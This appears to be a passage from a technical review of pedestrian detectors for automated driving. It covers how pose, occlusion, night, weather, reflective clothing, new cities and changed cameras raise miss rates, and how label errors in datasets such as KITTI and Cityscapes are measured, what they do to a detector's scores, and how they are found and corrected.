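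The largest controlled comparison concerns pose. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The miss rate for people standing with their legs together was 6.8 percentage points higher than for people with their legs apart or bent. The miss rate for people seen from the side, as a driver sees someone crossing the road, was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for those facing away. When the researchers repeated the analysis on pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, every gap kept its direction and none changed by more than about 1.5 points, so small size does not explain the gaps.

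Rarity does not explain all of the differences in miss rate either. People with straight elbows made up 75% of the pedestrians, but their miss rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than that of people with bent elbows. Side views were slightly more common than back views and still harder to detect. These shares describe the test images, and the training images may have had a different mix. Even so, the rarest group fairly often does not have the highest miss rate.

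Occlusion had the largest effect in the study. Hiding a lower-body joint, such as a knee or ankle, was associated with a 21-point increase in the miss rate, compared with 12 points for the upper body and 5 for the head. Such occlusion usually occurs when a person steps out from behind a parked car.

The same study also contains evidence that training data matter. The researchers further trained a general detector, YOLOv12-S, on CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrians in city streets. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the gap between standing and walking legs fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5, to the disadvantage of people seen from the side. The network's design stayed the same, so the new images or the extra training changed who went undetected.

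### Darkness and weather

In Li's tests, the four general detectors missed on average 8% of adults by day and 13% at night, while the four detectors built specially for pedestrians missed 29% and 63%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues say they used versions of three of these specialised models that were trained on CityPersons, and Li's team describes the CityPersons images it tested as entirely daytime. If Li's versions were trained the same way, those three models were trained without night images. That would explain much of the specialised detectors' poorer performance at night, but the two groups also differ in design, and nobody retrained them on night images to check.

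In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images, 12,424 of them from BDD100K, then tested them on ACDC, a dataset of streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Scores fell in these conditions, by up to 62.9% at night.

The night figure needs some caution because Mahin's team gave cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight in the average score, although the night images contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. A few badly detected trucks can therefore lower the whole score. The clear-weather baseline came from a different dataset, BDD100K, so every comparison changes the dataset as well as the weather. The team attributes the whole loss to the conditions, which the study's design does not support.

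Rain raised the average miss rate for adults in Li's study from 18% to 29%. The average gap between children and adults was no smaller in rain than in dry weather, although Li's team reports that the gap was no longer significant for three of the four specialised detectors. The miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which implies that the sample contained about 20 children. With so few, even a large gap could easily fail to reach significance.

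### Reflective clothing

Cars on sale have a related weakness in the dark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but has no such benefit on unlit roads at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested for the institute whether more visible clothes or better street lighting would help. They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin moving over a crosswalk in the dark. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips at the joints, an arrangement that helps human drivers recognise a moving person.

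The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one of its trials. The Honda CR-V never slowed for the jacket or the strips, although it did slow for black clothing when the street was lit. The Mazda CX-5 never slowed for the strips either. It cut its speed by 53% for the jacket without street lighting, compared with 30% for plain black clothing.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) warned that clothes worn for safety may make people harder for the technology to recognise, which fairly describes the results for two of the cars. A gap in the training data is a plausible cause, since a detector trained on few images of people in reflective strips may not recognise a row of bright bars as a body. Kidd and Spivey similarly suggest that the strips may break up the human outline, but they call the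 cause unclear and also consider that the hardware may be inadequate.

Other explanations also fit the results. Light reflected from the strips might overload the camera, or the software might discard bright patches as signs or lamps. Glare alone is a poor explanation for the Mazda, because the reflective jacket improved its braking. The test measured only what each car did, and two of the three also used radar, so it is unclear whether the fault lies in the camera, the detector or the rule for when to brake. To find the cause, a manufacturer would have to run recordings of the trials through the detector and then retrain it on data that includes reflective clothing.

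### New cities and countries

The nuScenes dataset covers both Boston and Singapore, where traffic keeps to opposite sides of the road, so researchers can use it to measure how a change of location affects a driving model. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test of SparseDrive, which plans a path from camera images and had been trained only on data from Boston. Its average path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate of its planned paths rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Letting the model adjust itself during the test recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost path accuracy.

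*RoCA* (2025) reports results for transfer in both directions between Boston and Singapore, which helps separate the effect of missing local data from the possibility that Singapore's roads might be harder to drive. In scenes with turns, a version of SparseDrive trained on Boston data had an error of 1.06 metres in Singapore, and further training on Singapore data reduced it to 0.79 metres. A version trained on Singapore data had an error of 1.01 metres in Boston, which fell to 0.67 metres after further training on Boston data. Since local data helped in both cities, its absence must account for a good part of the loss. All these figures come from open-loop tests, so they are only a loose guide to real crashes.

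*ScenePilot-4K* (2026) tested vision-language models in countries that drive on the left after training them only on data from countries that drive on the right. Their scene descriptions held up fairly well, but their planning suffered more. Driving on the other side changes which lane a vehicle should turn into, while pedestrians look much the same.

*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that recording in several places helps more than recording longer in one, but its evidence is weaker than its title suggests. The experiment compared two training sets of 63,000 scenarios each, one from a single dataset, nuPlan, and one that mixed nuPlan with a second dataset, Argoverse 2. The mixture reduced the model's prediction error on new Argoverse 2 scenarios by 16.5%. However, only the mixture included Argoverse 2 data, so familiarity with the test's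 own dataset could explain the gain. A model trained on three times as much Argoverse 2 data alone still did worse than the one trained on the mixture. That would support the title, but the larger model run was unstable and was not repeated. The models also worked from the positions and speeds of road users, without camera images.

### Changed cameras, calibration and timing

A dataset can cover the right places and weather but still be unrepresentative if it was recorded with different sensors from those the vehicle uses. BEVFusion, a detector that locates objects in three dimensions, was trained with six cameras that each covered 80 degrees. *UniDrive* (2024) reports that its score fell to 1.8% with six cameras that each covered 60 degrees. Moving and turning the cameras without changing their lenses caused a much smaller drop of 5.9%.

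The lens matters because an object's size in the image is inversely proportional to the tangent of half the viewing angle. If both images have the same width in pixels, going from 80 to 60 degrees enlarges everything by tan 40° / tan 30°, or about 1.45. A detector that has learned to judge distance from apparent size will then place a pedestrian who is 20 metres away at about 14 metres, even if it recognises the person correctly.

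A camera's mounting height also changes how large people appear. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) simulates a fixed roadside camera at heights from 1.5 to 7.5 metres. Detection was best, at 90.6%, with a low camera pointing steeply down, and worsened above 5 metres as people appeared smaller. These figures do not apply to a car's camera, which has a different view, but it too detects people less well when they appear smaller.

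Calibration errors arise when the software has the wrong figures for a camera's position or lens. On flat ground, a camera at height *h* is at a distance *d* = *h* / tan α from a point it sees at an angle α below the horizon. Suppose a camera sits 1.2 metres above the road but the software assumes 1.5. The software will place a pedestrian who is 24 metres away at 30 metres, and the car may brake too late. *UrbanVGGT* (2026) measured the same kind of error in estimates of pavement width from street photographs. Assuming a camera height of 2.0 metres instead of 2.5 made the estimates 0.38 metres too narrow on average and reduced the share within half a metre of the true width from 95.5% to 65.5%.

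Timing errors between sensors also shift the recorded positions of objects. Many cars combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. If the camera takes its picture a tenth of a second after the lidar scan, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second has moved half a metre. Developers who copy boxes from the lidar scan onto the picture will put the cyclist's box half a metre behind the cyclist. More data will not average out this error, because the box always trails the movement, and a detector trained on such boxes learns the same lag.

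### Simulated images

Simulated images can fill some of these gaps, and aircraft developers use them for runways, but simulators have gaps too. Pathiraja and colleagues found that adding clouds in the Carla simulator darkened the sky but made the street brighter, so a detector trained on its cloudy scenes would learn the wrong lighting. They also had only 50 pedestrian figures available. If all the generated images share a background colour or a pattern of noise, a detector can learn that as well.

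Generated images helped in one controlled case. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested it in Boston, where its mean average precision was 10.2%. They then used an image generator to redraw street layouts with the look of Boston, taken from unlabelled Boston video. The positions of lanes, cars and people stayed the same, so the existing labels still fitted. Training on these images and then on the real Singapore images raised the score to 13.1%.

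When the generator used descriptions of Singapore instead, the score was 11.2%. About a third of the improvement therefore came from simply having more pictures, and the rest came from their resemblance to the place where the model would be used. Even the better score is low, and redrawing a street in Boston's colours does not teach a model the layout of Boston's junctions.

The experiment does not show how much worse a detector performs when simulated images replace real ones, because Qian's team always finished training with real images. Measuring that would require training one detector on simulated images and an identical one on the same number of real images, then testing both on the same real streets. The team's reference model was trained on all of nuScenes, including images from Boston. It had 28,130 real training examples, compared with 12,435 for the Singapore model, so its advantage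 reflects the amount of data as well as the location.

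## Wrong labels and what they do to a detector

A dataset that represents the conditions of use well can still produce a dangerous detector if its labels are wrong. If an annotator leaves a pedestrian unmarked, standard training treats that person as background.

### How people and programs make labels

Developers begin with written instructions that define each class and explain how to draw its boxes. Annotators, who often work for an outside company, apply the instructions to each image, and reviewers check some of the results. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about this process with 20 people at six companies and four research organisations in Europe, all working on driving systems.

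Instructions for annotators often run to more than 140 pages and still leave cases open, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One interviewee warned that annotators differ in how they interpret an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object. Such differences can lead a vehicle to misjudge distance. Suppose a parked car hides a man's lower legs, and the annotator ends his box where the visible part of him stops, half a metre above the ground. A detector trained on such boxes will do the same. If the vehicle judges distance from the lower edge of the box, using a camera 1.2 metres above a flat road, it will place a man who is 15 metres away at about 26 metres.

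Labelling rules also change during a project. Interviewees described sending finished batches back because someone had added a new property to the labels, and one interviewee could not tell which version of the annotations had caused which problem. Annotators who don't know what the labels are for have little to guide them in cases the instructions don't cover.

Many of the other errors come from cutting costs. Pay is too low to attract people who know the subject, staff turnover is high, and annotators skip difficult cases to meet their quotas. One interviewee reported a cut in manual checks from 10% to 5%. Another estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling the data properly would have. These accounts are recollections, so they explain how errors arise but don't measure how common they are.

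Some objects are hard to label even for a careful annotator with plenty of time. *Labels Are Not Perfect* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in lidar scans, where annotators draw three-dimensional boxes around clusters of reflected points. The laser reaches only the near side of a car, so the annotator may have to guess its length. If the car is distant or partly hidden, the scan may show only a few points on one corner.

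Developers now automate part of the labelling, for example by running an existing detector over new recordings and using its boxes as labels, with or without human correction. Chadwick and Newman (2019), in *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, labelled 17,553 training images of vehicles this way. They improved the labels for distant vehicles by adding a zoom camera, which the detector they were training would not have. Even so, one of their example images has no box for the car immediately in front. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) uses boxes from general-purpose vision-language models instead, and also has to reduce the effect of their errors during training.

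An automatic labeller leaves out whatever it cannot detect, and a detector trained on its labels learns to treat those objects as background. A test set labelled the same way has the same gaps. Chadwick and Newman's detector had an average precision of 0.528 against automatic test labels but only 0.302 against hand-drawn labels. The hand-labelled images were a subset of the test set, so some of the difference may come from the choice of images.

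### Errors in two driving datasets

The best measurements of real label errors come from Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They relabelled four public datasets, including two of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) had earlier relabelled one class of object in part of KITTI.

Penquitt's team divided the work into small tasks and bought 5,000 hours of labour from a provider in India. Annotators first put a point on every object of one class, and two more people in turn looked for any they had missed. Others drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then chose its class. KITTI had no published labelling rules, so the researchers inferred them from the existing labels.

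Relabelling increased the number of labelled objects in KITTI from 39,597 to 63,348. Experts also searched samples of images for objects without labels. By their count, the original annotators had missed 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The new labels still left out 11.6% in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes.

KITTI's original annotators marked some areas "don't care" and deliberately labelled nothing inside them, so the table gives KITTI's errors with and without those areas. For Cityscapes, the table covers only the 500 validation images, which Penquitt's team relabelled from scratch.

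| Images and objects compared | Missing | Misaligned | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, whole image | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 |
| KITTI, outside "don't care" areas | 6,650 | 6,698 | 1,021 |
| – at least 25 pixels tall | 1,865 | 4,517 | 961 |
| – at least 40 pixels tall | 545 | 2,301 | 704 |
| Cityscapes validation images | 1,242 | 1,255 | 64 |
| – at least 25 pixels tall | 1,002 | 1,035 | 64 |
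| – at least 40 pixels tall | 582 | 698 | 55 |

Most of the objects missing from KITTI's labels are small, but a small object in the image can still be close enough to matter. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 30 metres, and a car at city speed may need much of that distance to stop.

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing labels are the main source of error in all four datasets. In KITTI, this is true of whole images, but outside the "don't care" areas misaligned boxes are as common as missing ones, and among taller objects they are four times as common. These counts depend partly on how the researchers defined the two errors. They called an object missing if its new box had an intersection over union of at most 0.1 with every original box, and misaligned if the best overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. An unlabelled pedestrian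 half hidden behind a labelled one can therefore count as misaligned. This evidently happened in the Cityscapes training images, where the comparison produced 1,130 misaligned boxes even though annotators kept every original box and only added new ones.

The errors are also uneven across classes. The number of labelled sitting people in KITTI rose from 222 to 1,030, while the number of labelled cars rose by 63%. In the Cityscapes validation images, labelled bicycles increased by 59% and people on foot by 4%. Some of the added bicycles had been inside boxes drawn around whole groups, and some of the sitting people may have been labelled "pedestrian" before. Even so, a single error rate for the whole dataset would be a poor guide to the errors for bicycles or sitting people.

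### Votes in place of a single answer

A normal label gives one class, with no measure of doubt. Penquitt and colleagues instead used soft labels, which record how the annotators' votes were split. If eight of eleven people call a figure a pedestrian and three call it a rider, the label is 0.73 pedestrian and 0.27 rider. Doubtful objects received up to 44 votes. Exact ties remained in fewer than one box in a thousand in both driving datasets, typically between a car and a van or between a person and a rider.

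The annotators' votes can still be wrong. They saw a proposed class and could accept it with one click. On a sample of Cityscapes objects, the proposed class received 88.8% of the votes, compared with 82.7% when other annotators chose without a proposal. There was no such effect on KITTI. Working without proposals took about twice as long, so labelling teams have a reason to keep them. The tendency to accept proposals could also lead people to approve an automatic labeller's mistakes.

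Most detectors and tests need a single label for each object, so the annotators' votes have to be combined. Penquitt's team kept an object only if one class had more than half the votes. Partly for this reason, the number of labelled cars in the Cityscapes validation images fell by 12.7%. If training data followed this rule, a dim shape that 45% of annotators recognised as a pedestrian would be labelled as background, although a cautious driver would slow down for it. Training directly on the votes avoids that loss. In Penquitt's trials, it made the confidence of one detector, RT-DETR, somewhat more accurate but had mixed results for another, YOLOv8.

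### The effect of a missing label on the score

Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) point out in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* that standard training treats any region without a box as background.

Take all the regions in the training images that look alike to the detector. Let *t* be the share that really contain a pedestrian, and η the share of those pedestrians without a label. If annotators never mark a pedestrian who isn't there, the share of regions with a label is

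*a* = (1 − η) × *t*

Let *q* be the score that the detector gives to these regions. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is −ln *q* for a region with a label and −ln(1 − *q*) for a region without one. The average loss is then

*L*(*q*) = −*a* ln *q* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *q*)

Its slope, −*a*/*q* + (1 − *a*)/(1 − *q*), is zero when *q* = *a*. Training therefore pushes the score towards (1 − η) × *t* instead of the true probability *t*.

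Suppose the vehicle acts on scores of at least 0.5. With complete labels, it responds whenever the probability of a pedestrian is at least 0.5. With η = 0.3, that probability must be at least 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. With η = 0.6, it would have to be at least 1.25, which is impossible, so the detector never reports a pedestrian, even one who is clearly visible in the image. The same is true of any η above 0.5.

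Which labels are missing therefore matters a great deal, even when the overall share missing is the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pedestrians stand partly behind parked cars, and annotators miss 60 of the 1,000. If the omissions are spread evenly, η is 0.06 for everyone and the required probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.53. If all 60 are partly hidden pedestrians, η is 0.6 for that group and the detector reports none of them.

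Research on learning from incomplete labels treats these as two different cases. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) calls an object's chance of receiving a label its propensity score, which is 1 − η here. The simplest methods assume this chance is the same for every object. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), real datasets often violate that assumption. KITTI does, since small objects and sitting people were much less likely to have labels than large cars.

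The calculation also rests on assumptions that real detectors meet only roughly:

- The network has enough examples and capacity to reach the minimum, but does not memorise individual labels.
- It can tell the poorly labelled group from the others by appearance. If it can't, the groups share one average η.
- Background regions enter the loss in their natural proportion. Many detectors use only a selection of them, and some use a modified loss, so their scores will differ from the formula.
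- The threshold stays at 0.5. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Teacher for Sparsely Annotated Object Detection*, found that the threshold that works best varies between detectors and between stages of training.

A developer can often undo the effect of scattered omissions by lowering the threshold. With η = 0.3 for everyone, a threshold of 0.35 restores the original behaviour. But if η is 0.6 for one group and zero for the rest, the developer must lower the threshold to 0.2 to detect that group as before. The vehicle would then also brake for any other shape with at least a one-in-five chance of being a pedestrian, including many that are not pedestrians.

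### Experiments with deliberate and real errors

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels by adding errors to labels on purpose. Chadwick and Newman did this with KITTI, training a small detector from scratch on each version of the labels. The table gives the detector's average precision for cars of moderate difficulty. It was 0.629 with the original labels, which contain the errors described above.

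| Damage to the training labels | Probability 0.25 | Probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes | 0.593 | 0.518 |
| Shifted and resized boxes | 0.577 | 0.502 |
| Spurious boxes | 0.560 | 0.587 |
| Wrong classes throughout an image | 0.506 | 0.385 |
| Missing, misplaced and spurious boxes together | 0.457 | 0.317 |

The detector kept more than 80% of its score with half of the boxes missing. The rows are not directly comparable, because the probability applies to each box in some rows and to each image in others. Doubling the number of spurious boxes seemed to improve the detector, which suggests that differences of two or three hundredths may be due to chance.

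Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*, studied very small objects in aerial photographs, averaging under 13 pixels across. Removing 60% of the labels lowered the mean average precision by less than 2 points, but the score with clean labels was only about 16, so the loss could be as much as an eighth. A box error of 30% cut the score nearly in half.

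This result does not show that misplaced boxes are the more serious error in general. At the 30% level, Zhu's team moved and resized every box at random by up to 30% of its width and height, whereas removing 60% of the labels left the other 40% intact. The objects were also small, so a shift of a few pixels matters more. On a 13-pixel object, moving the box 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or about 30%, reduces its intersection over union with the true box to 0.32.

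Zhu and colleagues also used two datasets with the same images, one labelled more carefully than the other. Training on the poorer labels gave a score of 14.8, compared with 15.8 for the better ones. In this comparison, real errors did about as much harm as a modest amount of artificial error.

Penquitt's team made the same comparison for street scenes, training three detectors on the original labels and again on the new ones. Training on the new labels raised average precision, measured against the new validation labels, by 0.4 to 1.5 points for Cityscapes and by 28 to 34 points for KITTI. However, it lowered average precision by 36 to 44 points when the detectors were measured against KITTI's original labels.

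Detectors trained on KITTI's original labels evidently learned not to report objects in the places where its annotators had stopped labelling, and they scored much lower once those objects counted. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which training set gives the better detector would take a third, independent set of labels. Their one piece of outside evidence is that Grounding DINO, a general detector they had not trained on either set, scored 39.4 against the new KITTI labels and 29.2 against the old.

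### Why average scores understate the danger

Detectors tolerate scattered errors because they do not form a pattern. Chadwick and Newman explain that networks learn simple regularities first and memorise individual examples later. If fewer than half the labels are wrong, and they are wrong in different ways, the correct labels dominate early training. Random shifts in box position partly cancel out in the same way. Zhu's team found that a network trained on misplaced boxes could draw more accurate boxes than the ones it had learned from.

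Labelling errors with a common cause, such as bounding boxes that always trail a moving cyclist, do not cancel out. Saeeda and colleagues cite earlier work for the conclusion that systematic mislabelling can do more harm than random mistakes.

Average precision makes detectors look more tolerant of missing labels than they are, because it uses scores only to rank detections. If annotators miss half of all cars at random, every car's score falls by about half, but the ranking stays much the same. This probably explains much of the KITTI result. By the formula, almost no car would pass a threshold of 0.5 when half the labels are missing, yet the average precision was still 0.518. An emergency brake needs a fixed threshold, so its developers need to know the miss rate at that threshold, but Chadwick and Newman evaluated every run by average precision.

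Averaging over classes also hides damage. Zhu and colleagues trained a detector called FCOS on data in which 40% of the objects had been given the wrong class. Its mean score fell only from 15.8 to 13.7. The score for vehicles, the most common class, hardly changed, from 24.5 to 24.2, but the score for swimming pools, a rare class, fell from 4.7 to zero. A second detector, Faster R-CNN, started with a much higher score for swimming pools, however, and lost only about a tenth of it.

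Most of these experiments also spread their errors at random, which is the mildest case according to the calculation above. None of them removed 60% of the labels from partly hidden pedestrians alone and then counted how many of those pedestrians the detector missed. The prediction that a detector would miss such a group entirely therefore rests on the formula and on indirect evidence such as the KITTI comparison.

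Some training methods are designed to ignore wrong labels. Chadwick and Newman trained two networks side by side and discarded from each one's training the labels that were hardest for the other to fit, on the theory that a label that contradicts the general pattern is probably wrong. With the combined errors at a probability of 0.5, this raised the average precision from 0.317 to 0.605. But a correct label on an unusual object is also hard to fit, and Zhu and colleagues report that methods of this kind work poorly for rare classes when they treat all classes alike. Developers who use such a method should check which labels are discarded, because these may include the few correct examples of a person in a wheelchair.

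## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Developers can rarely recheck every label. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car programme whose expert auditors could not check everything that outside labelling companies delivered. Most detection methods therefore rank labels by how likely they are to be wrong, and people review the list from the top. Precision, the share of reviewed labels that are wrong, determines how many labels people must review to find each error. Recall, the share of all wrong labels that reach the reviewers, limits how much the review can improve the data.

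### Comparing annotators

The simplest method needs no model. Two people label the same images independently, and reviewers look at the places where they differ. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two annotators each judge 1,000 boxes and each call 50 of them pedestrians, but only 30 of those are the same boxes. They agree on 96% of the boxes, although guessing at those rates would already produce 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

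κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

Double labelling also gives an estimate of how many objects both annotators missed. If one annotator finds 80 pedestrians, the other finds 75, and 60 are on both lists, then the second annotator found three quarters of the first one's pedestrians. If the second annotator found the same share of all pedestrians, there are 100 in total, and five are on neither list. This assumes that the annotators miss pedestrians independently. A pedestrian half hidden behind a van is hard for both to see, so the true number missed is probably higher.

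### Confident learning

Labelling everything twice is expensive, so other methods use a model as the second annotator. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed for data with one class per example, works as follows:

1. Divide the data into four parts, train a model on three, and have it predict class probabilities for the fourth. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
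2. For each class, take the examples labelled with it and average the probability the model gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each example to the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches several, choose the most probable class.
4. Count how many examples with each label were assigned to each class, and estimate from this how often one class is mislabelled as another.
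5. Rank the examples whose assigned class differs from their label, then review or remove them.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.60 for cyclists. An example labelled "pedestrian" becomes a suspect if the model gives it a 0.65 probability of being a cyclist. An example labelled "cyclist" with a 0.65 probability of being a pedestrian does not, because the model's probabilities for pedestrians are usually much higher. Now suppose 1,000 examples are labelled "pedestrian", and 760 of them reach the pedestrian threshold, 40 reach the cyclist threshold and 200 reach neither. The estimated error rate is 40/800, or 5%, so about 50 of the 1,000 should be labelled "cyclist".

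Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. This is doubtful for street scenes, where annotators miss hidden and distant people more often than others. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the errors that confident learning flagged did not match those that people recognised.

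*Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (Chachuła, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to bounding boxes by grouping labels with the predictions that overlap them. A prediction with no label suggests that a label is missing, and a label with no prediction suggests that the label is spurious. If a group has both but their classes differ, the label's class may be wrong. If the classes match, its box may be misplaced. In tests with deliberately damaged labels, the method found nearly 80% of the errors of most kinds while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of the sound labels. Finding the same share of missing labels meant a false-alarm rate of about 30%.

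*ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) ranks whole images by a combined score for overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and swapped classes. It counts a prediction as evidence of an overlooked object only if the detector's confidence exceeds 95%. This reduces false alarms, but detectors are seldom that confident about objects that annotators overlook.

### Inspecting the loss

In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) calculate the training loss separately for each box. A high loss means the detector's prediction differs strongly from the label. They check the labelled boxes as well as the predicted ones, because a spurious label on an empty road may have no prediction near it.

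For a missing label, the main part of the loss is −ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the detector's score for the unlabelled box. The table shows part of an invented review list, in which eleven people judge whether each box contains a pedestrian.

| Unlabelled box | Score *q* | Loss | Votes for "pedestrian" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man beside a parked van | 0.97 | 3.51 | 11 of 11 | Add label |
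| Person on a poster | 0.95 | 3.00 | 1 of 11 | No change |
| Half-hidden child | 0.60 | 0.92 | 9 of 11 | Add label |
| Narrow road sign | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 of 11 | No change |

Suppose a dataset has 50 unlabelled pedestrians and the first 100 suspected errors include 40 of them, giving 40% precision and 80% recall. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, the eleven votes needed to review one suspected error took 38 seconds of paid work. At that rate, 100 reviews would take about 63 minutes, or 95 seconds per error found. If the next 200 reviews found only five more errors, each would take about 25 minutes to find. The last five pedestrians are not on the list because the detector drew no box around them.

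Schubert and colleagues reviewed the 200 strongest suspected label errors in each of several real datasets. In KITTI, 47.5% of the suspects were real errors, but most of these were spurious labels and none was a missing label. Later relabelling found thousands of unlabelled objects in KITTI, even outside the "don't care" areas that Schubert's team had excluded. Labels that the detector does not recognise at all have such a high loss that they can rank above missing labels and fill the top of the list. In Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the first 200 suspects also included no missing labels. When the team kept only boxes that overlapped little or not at all with any label, precision rose from 11.5% to 71.5%, and every error found was a missing label. Reviewers therefore need a separate list for each kind of error.

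Tests with simulated errors make these methods look better than they are. For *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) added random errors to the Cityscapes labels and trained a network to detect them. Its recall was 96% on simulated errors and 70% on real ones, while its precision fell from 40% to 6.6%, or about 15 reviews for each real error found. The 70% recall is itself too high, because the list of real errors included only those that this network or one other method had already proposed. The 6.6% precision may be too low, since some of the "false alarms" could be real errors missing from the list.

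### Comparing sensors and moments

A lidar scan can reveal objects that an annotator overlooked in a camera image. In *LMD* (2023), a second model estimated which of a lidar detector's boxes were probably right even though they matched no label. Of the 100 highest-ranked boxes in KITTI, 92 were real annotation errors with one detector and 97 with another, compared with 20 and 27 when the boxes were chosen at random. However, more than 90 of the boxes in each list were cars, and only four in the first list and seven in the second were pedestrians, so the high precision is weak evidence of how well the method finds errors in pedestrian labels.

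Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one camera detector and one lidar detector on nuScenes and checked which labelled objects each one found. Neither detector found 31.2% of the objects, and the share was 37.1% for pedestrians, 46.0% for bicycles and 58.3% for objects more than 50 metres away. The study was meant to improve how the two sensors are combined, but it also shows a limit of label checking, because neither detector would have revealed missing labels for these objects. The share is probably higher among objects that really lack labels, since annotators tend to miss objects that are hard to see.

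Recordings also allow checks over time. Kang's team, from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, built a system called Fixy that links a lidar detector's boxes from frame to frame into tracks. It sets aside every track that contains a human label and ranks the rest by how plausible their sizes and speeds are, judging by existing labels. In one of the team's examples, a truck appears in two frames with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If these values have likelihoods of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the track's score is

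(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 ≈ −1.17

A flickering false detection would have implausible sizes or speeds and score lower than the truck, so the truck goes to an auditor first. In one 15-second scene, auditors had found 24 unlabelled objects, and Fixy ranked 18 of them among the top ten suspected errors for their class. Across the scenes with errors in a public dataset from Lyft, 69% of Fixy's top ten suspected errors were real, compared with 39% for the better of two rankings based on a hand-written rule. Fixy also found a motorcycle that both the annotators and the first internal audit had missed. It was close to the car, but other vehicles had hidden it for all but a fraction of a second.

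### REC✓D

REC✓D, short for "rechecked", combines automatic detection with human correction. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* introduced it in August 2025 and tested it on the pedestrians in KITTI. It has four steps:

1. Train a detector on the existing labels and run it on the images to be checked. The researchers trained two detectors, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, on 5,984 images and checked 1,497 others.
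2. Score the predicted boxes that disagree with the labels. The researchers tried loss inspection, ObjectLab and MetaDetect, which trains a second model to estimate whether a prediction is right.
3. Send the suspects to reviewers as short questions. Eleven people say whether the box contains a real human, and eleven say what the person is doing. If the answers are divided, eleven more people answer each question.
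4. Multiply the share of people who saw a human by the share who saw someone standing, walking or running. The product is the probability that the box contains a pedestrian, and a high value leads to a corrected label.

To measure what this process missed, the researchers also labelled every pedestrian in the 1,497 images from scratch, with an average of 48 answers per box. Experts who searched 200 of these images found only two people who might still be unlabelled, compared with 377 labelled pedestrians.

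The original dataset had 896 pedestrian labels in these images. The new labels revealed 97 missed pedestrians and 109 with badly fitting boxes, counting only clear cases at least 25 pixels tall and outside "don't care" areas. Dividing these 206 errors by the sum of 206 and 896 gives the paper's headline estimate that at least 18% of annotations are missing or inaccurate. The same calculation gives 49% when counting every human figure and 13% when counting only clear cases at least 40 pixels tall, so the "at least" holds only for the chosen minimum height.

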